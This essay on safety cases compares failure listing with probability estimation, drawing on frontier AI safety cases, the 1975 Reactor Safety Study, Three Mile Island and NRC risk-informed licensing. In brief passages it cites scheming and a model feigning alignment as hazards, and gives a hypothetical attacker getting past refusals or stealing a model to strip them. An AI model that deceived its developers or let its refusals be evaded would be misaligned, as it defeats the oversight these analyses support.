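# Listing possible failures versus estimating probabilities in AI safety cases

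## Safety cases and the two ways to argue that a model is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and whoever has authority over the system, such as a board of directors or a regulator, relies on it when deciding whether to go ahead. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, several developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have taken up the idea.

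There are two main ways to argue that a model is safe enough. Failure listing means naming the ways the system could cause harm and addressing each one. Probability estimation means calculating or judging how likely harm is and comparing the result with a limit. Many safety cases mix the two, and it isn't always clear from the finished document which one the conclusion mainly depends on.

### The parts of a safety case

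*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the top claim that the safety case has to establish. The arguments are sub-claims that would together make the top claim true. Evidence supports the sub-claims, and the scope defines the use and setting in which the argument holds. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. Good test results are not enough on their own, because someone still has to explain why they are sufficient to show that the system is safe.

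Their example is a chat model that anyone with a free online account can use, with a second AI that flags suspicious use to staff. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The sub-claims make up an inability argument, meaning that the model lacks the skills to cause such harm because it stays below a series of "red lines", levels of skill that experts consider dangerous. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside red-teamers, people who try to make the model misbehave. The scope leaves a margin for a year of improvement from better prompting and added software, and for some further training. Once progress uses up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

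This sketch uses a list of sub-claims to argue for a top claim that is a probability. Test results of this kind show what a model failed to do. To support the figure of one in ten million, a developer would also need an argument about how often the model would cause harm in the remaining ways.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sketches a safety case whose top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, with no number attached. Under that goal are two dangerous events: the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, the developer has to show controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

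### Why AI developers borrowed the idea

British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following set design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, since a company could follow every rule without asking whether its own plant was safe. One was the July 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the offshore safety case regulations of 1992 to the public inquiry that followed. Those regulations required operators to argue that their installations were safe and get the regulator to accept the argument.

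Much of the appeal of safety cases is that frontier AI has few settled design rules to follow. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, favours them partly because developers take different approaches and each can fit the argument to its own model. AISI also expected that stronger models would need new kinds of argument. Capability tests were enough for the models of 2024, which were too weak to pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included versions of safety cases in their plans for highly capable models. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

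Some researchers doubt that the idea of a safety case has carried over to AI intact. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI developers mostly argue from tests on a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout the design, and the final tests are only part of the case for it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that because of haste and AI-written documents, a coherent safety case may no longer prove that any person understands the system.

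In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against proposals to make AI companies halt development whenever outside auditors find their safety argument unconvincing. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue. This objection applies to a list of possible failures if nobody has agreed what counts as a good enough answer to each one, and to a probability estimate if nobody has agreed how to derive it.

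### Hazards, pathways and trees

A hazard is a state or property of a system that could lead to harm. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) use the example of an ocean to explain how a hazard differs from a risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a large liner. In their account, safeguards reduce risk but never bring it to zero. For an AI model, the hazard might be the ability to write working attack software.

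A failure mode is a particular way in which a component, a safeguard or the model itself can fail. For example, a filter may catch harmful requests in English but miss them in another language. A risk pathway is a chain of steps from a hazard to a harm. Barrett and colleagues, for instance, trace the pathway of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, using an imaginary robotics company that lets an AI agent write the code for robots working alongside people.

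Engineers draw pathways as trees, and an event tree works forwards. In the version that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in its glossary entry *Event tree*, the analyst starts with a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and asks in turn whether each safety system works, such as reactor shutdown or emergency cooling. The tree splits on each answer, and each branch ends either in safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core.

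A fault tree works backwards from one of those failures. If the emergency cooling did not start, for example, the analyst looks for every combination of faults that could explain it and joins them with ANDs and ORs. Perhaps both pumps failed (an AND), or the power supply to both of them failed (an OR). According to the NRC's entry *Fault tree*, the analyst keeps dividing the faults until reaching parts and operator actions with recorded failure rates.

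Both diagrams are useful even without numbers. For example, the fault tree above shows that two pumps sharing one power supply give less protection than they seem to.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick define risk by three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Each scenario gets one line in a table with three entries, and the risk is the whole table:

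R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The NRC defines risk by the same three questions in its glossary entry *Probabilistic risk analysis* (2007).

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence" rather than use the common shorthand, probability times consequence. Multiplying gives one expected death for both a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. In a footnote, they define a hazard as the same table without the probabilities, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}.

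That footnote describes the two forms of safety argument rather well. Failure listing identifies the scenarios, generally with some idea of how bad each would be. Probability estimation adds how likely each scenario is, so it needs the scenarios first. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the standard engineering method for such estimates, follows this order. In the National Research Council's *Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (1991), the analyst develops the scenarios with event trees, uses fault trees to work out how each event in them could come about, and only then adds numbers. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) finds that PRA shares a foundation with failure modes and effects analysis, a qualitative method, because both trace how the failure of a part spreads to the whole system.

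So an estimate leaves out any failure that is missing from its list. Critics made this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American estimate of the risk from nuclear plants. They argued that a finite analysis can't cover endless possible scenarios, and that the danger lies in the ones the analysts didn't think of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point about the method but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because every alternative to a reactor has unimagined scenarios too. They propose adding a line labelled "other" to the table and estimating its probability as for the rest. That estimate can always draw on the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would have its own line.

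That evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. If a type of accident has not occurred in T years of operation, a common statistical rule gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/T on its yearly rate. To meet the one-in-ten-million limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues on that evidence alone, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an accident. Kaplan and Garrick would combine the record with background knowledge of the design, which reduces the number of years needed. But for a new AI model, the record may cover only a few months and there is little background knowledge, so the "other" line is mostly judgement.

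### One pathway, argued both ways

Both forms can be illustrated with a hypothetical developer who wants to release a model to the public. One pathway to harm has three steps: an attacker gets the model to comply with a harmful request, the model provides something useful that the attacker lacked, and the attacker uses it to shut down a hospital's computers.

| Step | Answer in a failure listing | Probability, given the steps before |
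|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets past the model's refusals | The developer trained the model to refuse; red-teamers found few ways round, and the developer closed them | 0.1 |
| The model supplies something the attacker lacked | In trials, novices with the model did little better than novices with a search engine | 0.2 |
| The attack on the hospital succeeds | Hospitals monitor their networks and keep offline backups | 0.05 |

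In failure listing, the developer uses the middle column to argue that each step is hard and that an attacker must succeed at all of them. In probability estimation, the developer multiplies the probabilities in the right-hand column (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001) and compares the result, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success for each attacker, with a limit.

A reader of the list can see what protects the hospital and can challenge each answer directly, for example by asking whether the red-teamers were skilled. AISI notes that a failed search for problems is weak evidence without some reason to trust the searchers. But the list does not show how much protection the answers provide together. Three safeguards that each stop nine attackers in ten let through one in a thousand, while three that each stop half let through one in eight, and the two sets could look much alike in a list. Paté-Cornell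 (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives, such as a "small" risk. An adjective is hard to compare with a risk limit or with the model's possible benefits.

The 0.001 figure can be compared, but it is easy to misread. It applies to one attacker, and with a hundred attackers a year the chance of at least one success is close to one in ten. It also assumes a single try at the first step. If an attacker can try twenty times, and each try has an independent 0.1 chance of working, the first probability rises to 0.88 and the product to about 0.009. The last probability also depends on skill. The people who get through the first two steps are probably the most able, and if half of them would succeed against the hospital, the last probability is 0.5 and the product is 0.01.

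The three inputs also differ in kind. The first might be a count from repeated tests, which Kaplan and Garrick would call a frequency. The last is more likely a degree of belief, which they call a probability. They accept the use of such beliefs where data are scarce, but they want the uncertainty shown as a family of curves instead of a single figure. If all three inputs were too low by a factor of three, the correct answer would be 0.027.

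The final figure also doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes. One excellent safeguard and two useless ones would give the same 0.001 (0.001 × 1 × 1). If someone found a reliable way around the first safeguard, the risk would rise to 0.01 in the original example but to 1 in this one.

Finally, both versions cover only one pathway. An attacker might instead steal the model and remove its refusals, which neither the list nor the product accounts for. If theft had a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, it would pose ten times the risk of the listed pathway, however carefully the developer had estimated the 0.001.

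Kaplan and Garrick hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation; people accept a risk as part of an option, along with that option's costs and benefits. For a new model, the options are usually to deploy it, restrict it (for example, to vetted customers) or withhold it. The practical question about any safety case is whether a list of possible failures, each with an answer, or an estimate of probability better helps someone choose among those options.

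## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the dispute over its numbers

The first full-scale trial of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. It estimated how often the core of an American power reactor would melt and how many people might die as a result. Just over three years later, the commission disowned the overall risk figure. Two months after that, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania brought the method back into favour.

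### Design basis accidents and Farmer's objection

Before the study, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until 1975, required designers to show that a plant could withstand a fixed list of "design basis accidents". *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives examples such as a major break in the reactor's cooling system or the stoppage of a main coolant pump. Engineers judged which accidents were credible enough to go on the list. They considered a loss of grid power credible, so every plant needed a way to cope with it, but designers could ignore a meteor strike, which was possible but not credible.

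In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, objected that this division was arbitrary. A designer had to guard against one accident but could ignore another that was almost equally likely, because the two fell on opposite sides of the line. Farmer wanted to analyse a whole spectrum of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). He drew a limit curve on which larger releases of radioactive iodine had to be correspondingly rarer. He bent the curve to be stricter about large releases because he thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

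General Electric, which built reactors, argued that the AEC's list of design basis accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones.

Nobody had produced believable probabilities. General Electric's statisticians tried in 1953 for the weapons reactors at Hanford in Washington state, but gave up, partly because they had trouble imagining all the paths to failure. In the mid-1960s the AEC obtained two estimates for a major accident. One was no more than once in 500 years of operation, and the other was between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion per year. General Electric later put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, which Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called "nonsense". Other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

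Hanauer nevertheless helped start the study, although he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The AEC had political reasons to go ahead. A 1957 report had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people but had not calculated the probability of one, and opponents of nuclear power quoted it constantly. An unpublished update raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000. According to Wellock, the AEC's leaders hoped that a new study would overshadow these reports, and this hope later affected how they presented the results.

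### How the study combined its trees

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people on the study for three years. The team analysed two plants in detail, one for each of the main American reactor types. They drew an event tree for each initial failure and a fault tree for each safety system, and estimated the probabilities from records of broken pumps, pipes and valves and of mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch of an event tree to get the frequency of one accident sequence, then added up the frequencies of the sequences that ended in a melted core to get the total frequency of core melts.

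With this method, analysts can estimate the failure rate of a system that has never failed, provided they know the failure rates of its parts. They also have to know how independent those parts' failures are, which is much harder to find out.

Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. The fault tree for "no emergency cooling" joins the two pump failures with an AND gate. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

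Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. This is a common-cause failure, and the fault tree needs a second branch for it, joined to the first with an OR:

- The shared cause disables both pumps: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Both pumps fail for separate reasons: 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00008
- Total: about 0.0011, or roughly 1 time in 1,000

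So the system fails about eleven times as often as the simple calculation suggests, although each pump is as reliable as before. A third identical pump would hardly help if the shared cause disables all three. The system would still fail about once in 1,000 demands, rather than the once in a million expected if failures were independent. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the event tree gives a break without cooling about once in a million years, rather than the once in ten million calculated by assuming independence.

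The analyst's guess that a tenth of failures share a cause therefore matters more than the measured failure rate of a pump. It is also the input with the least data, because engineers see many pumps fail alone but very few fail together.

### The results and the comparisons

Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years (years of operation at a single reactor). They gave an uncertainty factor of five in each direction, for a range from once in 4,000 to once in 100,000. The United States expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, so the central estimate implied a 1 in 200 chance of a melt somewhere in the country each year.

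This was much worse than nuclear officials had expected. They had long treated a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, and Wellock credits the study's 1974 draft, which gave one in 17,000, with ending their reliance on the one-in-a-million figure. The main contributors to the risk were also a surprise, because they were small coolant leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than the huge pipe breaks that had dominated the design basis.

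The team expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. To estimate deaths, they combined the possible releases with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways. They calculated that an accident that killed at least 1,000 people soon afterwards would happen once in 100 million years at a given plant.

The executive summary compared these figures with those for other dangers. For 100 reactors, an accident killing 1,000 or more people was as likely as a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city, about one in a million per year. An individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles and one in two million for lightning.

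These comparisons left out most of the possible deaths. According to a footnote, the graphs covered only people who died soon after an accident. A table elsewhere in the summary showed that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 cancers per year, mostly over a few decades, so the total could run into thousands. The summary also compared modeled figures for reactor accidents with counted figures for car and aircraft accidents.

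### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

After complaints from Congress, the commission asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and past defenders of the study, to examine it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they called event trees and fault trees sound and thought the regulator should use them more. They also thought the study's team had made the study of reactor safety more rational and had mapped many accident sequences for the first time. The work had already led plants to address a check valve problem that was the largest contributor to the melt frequency in one reactor type.

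They also defended the use of expert judgement. Betting odds on a horse race are only opinions, but over many races they match the results remarkably well, because the people who set them have seen many races. Lewis and colleagues worried mainly about judgements on events that nobody had any experience of, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. (Someone who estimates the chance of a new kind of AI accident is in the same position.)

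They most harshly criticised a calculation about control rods, which slide into the core to stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail one time in a trillion. If all three failed in 1% of the cases where one did, they would fail one time in a million. The team could not tell which figure was nearer the truth, so they multiplied the two and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

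Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The lower figure was absurdly low, and the team had no reason to think that the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two gives about one in two million, 500 times the team's figure. As better evidence, the reviewers cited a test at a German reactor in which staff found the whole shutdown system inoperable. Counting that as one failure in 659 reactor-years suggested that shutdown would fail about six times in 100,000 attempts, four to five times as often as Rasmussen's team had estimated. Where data were so thin, the reviewers preferred an upper and a lower bound to a single number.

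Rasmussen's team made a similar mistake with earthquakes. They concluded that earthquakes added little risk, because at least two safety systems would have to fail together, and they used the same square-root method to estimate how often that would happen. But an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once and can easily break several systems.

The reviewers also looked at the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which happened while the study was under way. The fire damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables and disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The last four pressure relief valves failed after five and a half hours. In an appendix, Rasmussen's team treated that time as the average of a random process and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. The valves actually failed because their shared air supply ran out. Lewis and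 colleagues compared this to a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank. The same formula gives the car about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

Some errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study sorted radioactive releases by size and added to each category a tenth of the probability of its neighbours, which raised the estimated risk for no good reason. It also made little allowance for operators improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done to save the reactor. But extending the results from two plants to about a hundred made some reactors look too safe, because many of them lacked a pump control that had cut one of the calculated melt frequencies tenfold.

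The reviewers found errors in both directions, so they could not say whether the estimated melt frequency was too high or too low. They were sure the factor of five understated the uncertainty but did not offer a figure of their own. Lewis repeated the point on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

### Could the list be complete?

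In the executive summary, Rasmussen's team conceded that nobody could prove the study had included every accident. They thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk, because a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel and they knew the physical processes that could melt it.

Lewis and colleagues agreed that no event tree or fault tree could be complete in a mathematical sense. An analyst could reasonably try to show only that the omissions were small, and they counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the total risk. No one had found such a sequence in the three years since the study's publication, but the members drew different conclusions from this. Some thought unknown sequences might raise the total risk by a small multiple at most, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One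 member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could analyse such a complex machine well enough to be confident of an accident frequency far below what experience had already shown.

The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the usual statistical rule, this shows only that the rate is probably below one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower than that limit, and the difference came entirely from its model.

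The reviewers found the argument for completeness unconvincing for common-cause failures and advised going back to a list. They named eight kinds of event that can disable many systems at once, including fires, earthquakes, floods and tsunamis, and human error. These causes were mostly known and few enough to count, so the best protection was to defend the plant against each one. The reviewers similarly advised that where data on any part of a plant were poor, analysts could still map the sequences, state what they did not know, and resist the pressure to put numbers on it.

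This was close to the old design basis approach, except that analysts would first use the trees to find out how an accident could spread through the plant, and therefore which answers were too weak.

### The commission withdraws its support

The reviewers thought the executive summary described the study poorly. It had a "soothing tone", played down the uncertainty and didn't show the full consequences of an accident. Several critics of the draft had asked the team to label the deaths in the graphs as "early fatalities", but the team had not. In the summary, the team stated that it made no judgement on whether nuclear risks were acceptable, but the reviewers found that the way the conclusions were presented suggested they were.

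The full report was also hard to check because it was nearly a foot thick and individual calculations ran across multiple appendices. One outside reviewer told the group that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final version.

On 18 January 1979 the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress its response. The commission had praised the study in 1975 as "a soundly based and impressive work", but it now withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. From then on, staff could send out the study only with a copy of the Lewis review attached.

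The commission still let staff use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but barred them from making the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision. Even so, a former official recalled a "chilling effect" on the staff, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web history *The Reactor Safety Study*.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work either, because of what Bartel describes as an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The valve appeared closed on the control panel. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly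 all the radioactivity.

The accident was a small coolant leak that operators made much worse, and Rasmussen's team had identified both small leaks and operator error as major contributors to risk. Until then, most safety work had concerned large pipe breaks. In a large break, the pressure drops quickly and automatic pumps flood the core. In a small one, the pressure stays high for longer, and much more depends on what the operators do. After the accident, official inquiries called for wider use of risk assessment, and PRA gradually became a normal part of nuclear regulation.

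Many people have concluded that the study's list of sequences was more useful than its totals. The list showed that operators should train for small leaks, whether a core would melt once in 20,000 years or once in 5,000. The commission had reached a similar view in January, when it rejected the overall figure and kept the comparisons between sequences.

But the list was useful largely because it ranked failures using estimated probabilities. Engineers already knew that pipes of every size could leak, and any thorough list would have included small leaks along with hundreds of other faults. Rasmussen's team moved small leaks towards the top by estimating how often they happened and how often the response to them would fail.

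Some errors make the estimate of total risk wrong but leave the ranking of accident sequences unchanged. If every failure rate is too low by a factor of three, sequences with the same number of failures stay in the same order. Omitting a sequence makes the total too low but doesn't change the order of the rest. Ignoring common-cause failures can change the order, because they affect some sequences much more than others. The pair of pumps above, with an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000, looks safer than a single valve that fails 1 time in 2,000. Once the analyst allows for a shared cause, the pair's estimated failure rate is about twice the valve's.

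The totals also had some use. The estimate of one in 20,000 was uncertain, but it was far enough from one in a million to show that officials had been complacent.

The list also did not predict the accident in detail. It included accidents of this kind, but no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed, and the pressurised-water plant the team had analysed came from a different manufacturer. Even the general warning did little good at the time. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not properly reflect the findings on small leaks and human error. A list or an estimate can improve safety only if someone changes the plant or the training because of it.

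### The estimate against the record

Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's central estimate implies about one core melt over that period. Three accidents have wrecked cores at large power stations: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted.

| | Core melts in about 20,000 reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
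|---|---|---|
| The study's central estimate | 1 expected | 1 in 20,000 |
| The top of its stated range | 5 expected | 1 in 4,000 |
| Record, counting accidents | 3 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| Record, counting melted reactors | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |

On this count, melts have been three to five times as frequent as the central estimate, which is within the stated range or at its edge. Chance could explain part of the gap, since three or more accidents would happen about 8% of the time if the true expectation were one. Whether Fukushima counts as three melts or one depends on how common causes are treated, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors.

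The comparison is rough because the study covered American reactors of the 1970s, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with little in common with them. American plants alone have had one core melt in about 4,500 reactor-years, and the central estimate gives a 20% chance of at least one over that many reactor-years. The team also warned against applying their figure to future reactors, which they expected to be safer. This makes the worldwide record look worse for the estimate, because safer reactors should have had fewer core melts than it predicts.

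Other experts have disagreed about the figure by large factors. A staff review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found the accident probabilities in the 1974 draft generally too high. In 1982 the consultancy Science Applications judged the study's probabilities too low, and an industry institute replied that the consultancy's own were too high by a factor of 30.

Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review, has since become one of the study's strongest defenders. In a 2015 talk that Bartel quotes, he argued that after 40 years no one had found an important accident sequence that the team had missed, and that the team's frequencies were "more or less right". He attributed their errors to a lack of data or experiments. A 1990 study of five American plants also supports the study. It drew on 15 more years of data and reached similar results, with somewhat lower risks. A German study of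 the Biblis plant agreed too, although its analysts used much the same techniques and could have missed the same problems.

Fukushima is the hardest case for Budnitz's claim. After the earthquake, the plant's emergency power came on as designed, and then the tsunami knocked it out. Rasmussen's team had identified a complete loss of power as an important route to a meltdown. They had also considered tsunamis but judged the risk negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. The team had therefore listed both the cause and the route, but misjudged the probability. Bartel notes that the study covered only events that start inside a plant, which might excuse the mistake. But according to the executive summary, the team had also analysed earthquakes, floods and tornadoes.

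A fixed list of accidents would not necessarily have worked better. If the list had included "tsunami", a designer would have pointed to a sea wall high enough for the largest expected wave, relying on the same judgement about how large that wave could be.

The accident record does show that Rasmussen's estimate was much closer to the truth than the expert judgement it replaced. Before the study, officials believed that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million per reactor-year. If they had been right, the chance of even two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have been about one in 5,000.

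The comparison with meteors depended on an estimate of only one accident that quickly kills 1,000 people in every 100 million reactor-years. No operating record will be long enough to check that estimate. The absence of such an accident so far shows only that the rate is probably below about one in 7,000 reactor-years.

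## How nuclear regulators use risk estimates in decisions

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to make more use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), although it had just withdrawn its support for the method's best-known result. Over the next two decades, it settled on a compromise in which a plant owner could use a risk estimate to argue for a change, but the change also had to pass engineering tests that involve no probabilities.

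### How the NRC came to use estimates it doubted

By 1984 analysts had finished enough PRAs for the regulator to review them as a group. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* expressed fairly high confidence in what the studies showed about which accident sequences mattered most, at least for accidents that start inside a plant, but less confidence in the frequencies. The data were fairly good for events that happen more than once in 1,000 reactor-years, but poor for rarer ones such as large earthquakes and common-cause failures. Estimates of how often a core would melt were uncertain by up to a factor of 10 in either direction for accidents that start inside the plant, and by a factor of 10 to 30 for those that start outside. Two analysts using the same data and assumptions could easily get answers that differed by a factor of three.

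The totals still could not be checked directly. The reviewers worried mainly that officials would accept the best estimate and forget the uncertainty.

In August 1986 the commission adopted safety goals that it could compare the estimates with. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks that people nearby face. This means a neighbour's yearly chance of dying soon after a reactor accident should be below 5 in 10 million, and their yearly chance of dying of cancer caused by one should be below 2 in a million.

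NUREG-1150, the 1990 study of five American plants, compared their estimated risks with these goals. For a typical pressurised-water reactor, the estimated risk of early death was one twenty-fifth of the goal, and the cancer risk was one thousandth of the goal. If the estimates were wrong by as much as the 1984 reviewers described, the cancer risk would still be below its goal, but the risk of early death might not be.

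In a 1995 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) committed to using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) more widely. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) highlights three conditions: staff should use PRA only as far as the methods and data allow, as a complement to the older rules, and in a way that supports defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that do not all depend on one another. PRA was meant to extend the existing list of design basis accidents and estimate their likelihood. The commission also wanted to use it to remove "unnecessary conservatism" from existing requirements, an aim that critics have watched closely.

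### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

In a risk-based decision, the estimate settles the matter: the regulator approves anything below a limit and refuses anything above it. In a risk-informed decision, the estimate is one input among several. The NRC chose the second approach for Regulatory Guide 1.174, which it first issued in 1998 and which covers changes that owners want to make to the terms of their licences. The 2018 revision, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets five tests:

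1. The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins, for example by meeting engineering codes with room to spare for errors in the data.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The owner monitors the effects.

The estimate mainly serves the fourth test. The other tests exist because a PRA leaves out some risks. The NRC staff write that the size of an unanalysed risk is difficult or impossible to determine, and give the influence of a company's organisation as an example of something no PRA can yet include. Defence in depth gives some protection against failures that nobody has listed. For example, a containment building can hold in radioactivity regardless of what caused the core to melt, as it did at Three Mile Island. So an owner can't use PRA results alone to show that the layers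 of protection are still balanced, and has to look for new common-cause failures through reasoning as well as calculation.

For the fourth test, the analyst estimates the change in core damage frequency, the expected number of damaged cores per reactor-year. The guide sorts the result into three regions:

| Estimated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | The NRC will consider the change without a calculation of the plant's total |
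| 1 to 10 in a million | The NRC will consider it only if the plant's total is below 100 in a million |
| Above 10 in a million | The NRC will not normally consider it |

The limits for a large, early release of radioactivity are one-tenth of those for core damage. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 100 in a million per year, one core would be damaged about every 100 years.

The staff describe the lines between the regions as "intentionally blurry" because the estimates are too rough to place a proposal exactly. They also want owners to track the cumulative effect of changes. Otherwise, an owner could make a hundred changes, each adding a risk of just under 1 in a million, and together they would use up the entire 100 in a million.

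### A request to run longer without a backup generator

Each of the three reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona has two emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling pumps if the grid fails. In 2005, a reactor was allowed to run for up to 72 hours with one generator out of service. The owner wanted 10 days so that it could overhaul a generator without shutting the reactor down. Mauldin (2005) made the owner's case in *Amendment to Technical Specifications 3.8.1, AC Sources*.

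The analysts expected one overhaul every three years, lasting 6.5 days and replacing about a day of existing maintenance. The extra 5.5 days raised the share of time that a generator was unavailable from 0.67% to 1.18%. When they reran the plant's PRA with the new figure, the core damage frequency rose by 0.3 in a million, to 14.4 in a million, and the frequency of a large early release rose by 0.02 in a million. Both increases were well inside the lowest region.

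Under a separate guideline in a companion guide, any single outage should add no more than 0.5 in a million to the probability of core damage. A full 10-day outage was estimated to add 0.64 in a million for one generator and 0.61 in a million for the other, slightly above the guideline. (These figures imply that the core damage frequency is about 2.6 times its normal level while a generator is out.) Mauldin pointed out that the guidelines are not strict limits.

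For the defence-in-depth test, the owner listed the power sources that would still be available: the second diesel generator, two connections to the grid and two gas turbines. Plant procedures would prohibit optional maintenance on the other generators during an outage, and staff would not schedule an outage when they expected storms or an unstable grid. The owner would also keep tracking the generators' reliability.

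The NRC approved the change in December 2006 (*Palo Verde, Units 1, 2, and 3*, 2006). A risk-based rule would have handled the case worse. The owner would have either passed on the yearly figure without restricting maintenance, or failed on the single-outage figure by a margin much smaller than the error in the estimate.

The yearly estimate was weak because it covered planned overhauls, while the new limit also applied to breakdowns. In December 2016 a generator at Unit 3 broke apart during a test. *Palo Verde* (Lochbaum, 2017) traces the failure to a slight misalignment left over from a breakdown in 1986. Repairs would take far longer than 10 days, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted two emergency extensions, the second allowing 62 days in total. On the 2005 figures, 62 days would add nearly 4 in a million to the probability of core damage, seven or eight times the guideline for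 one outage. Portable generators brought in for the repair period would have reduced that increase.

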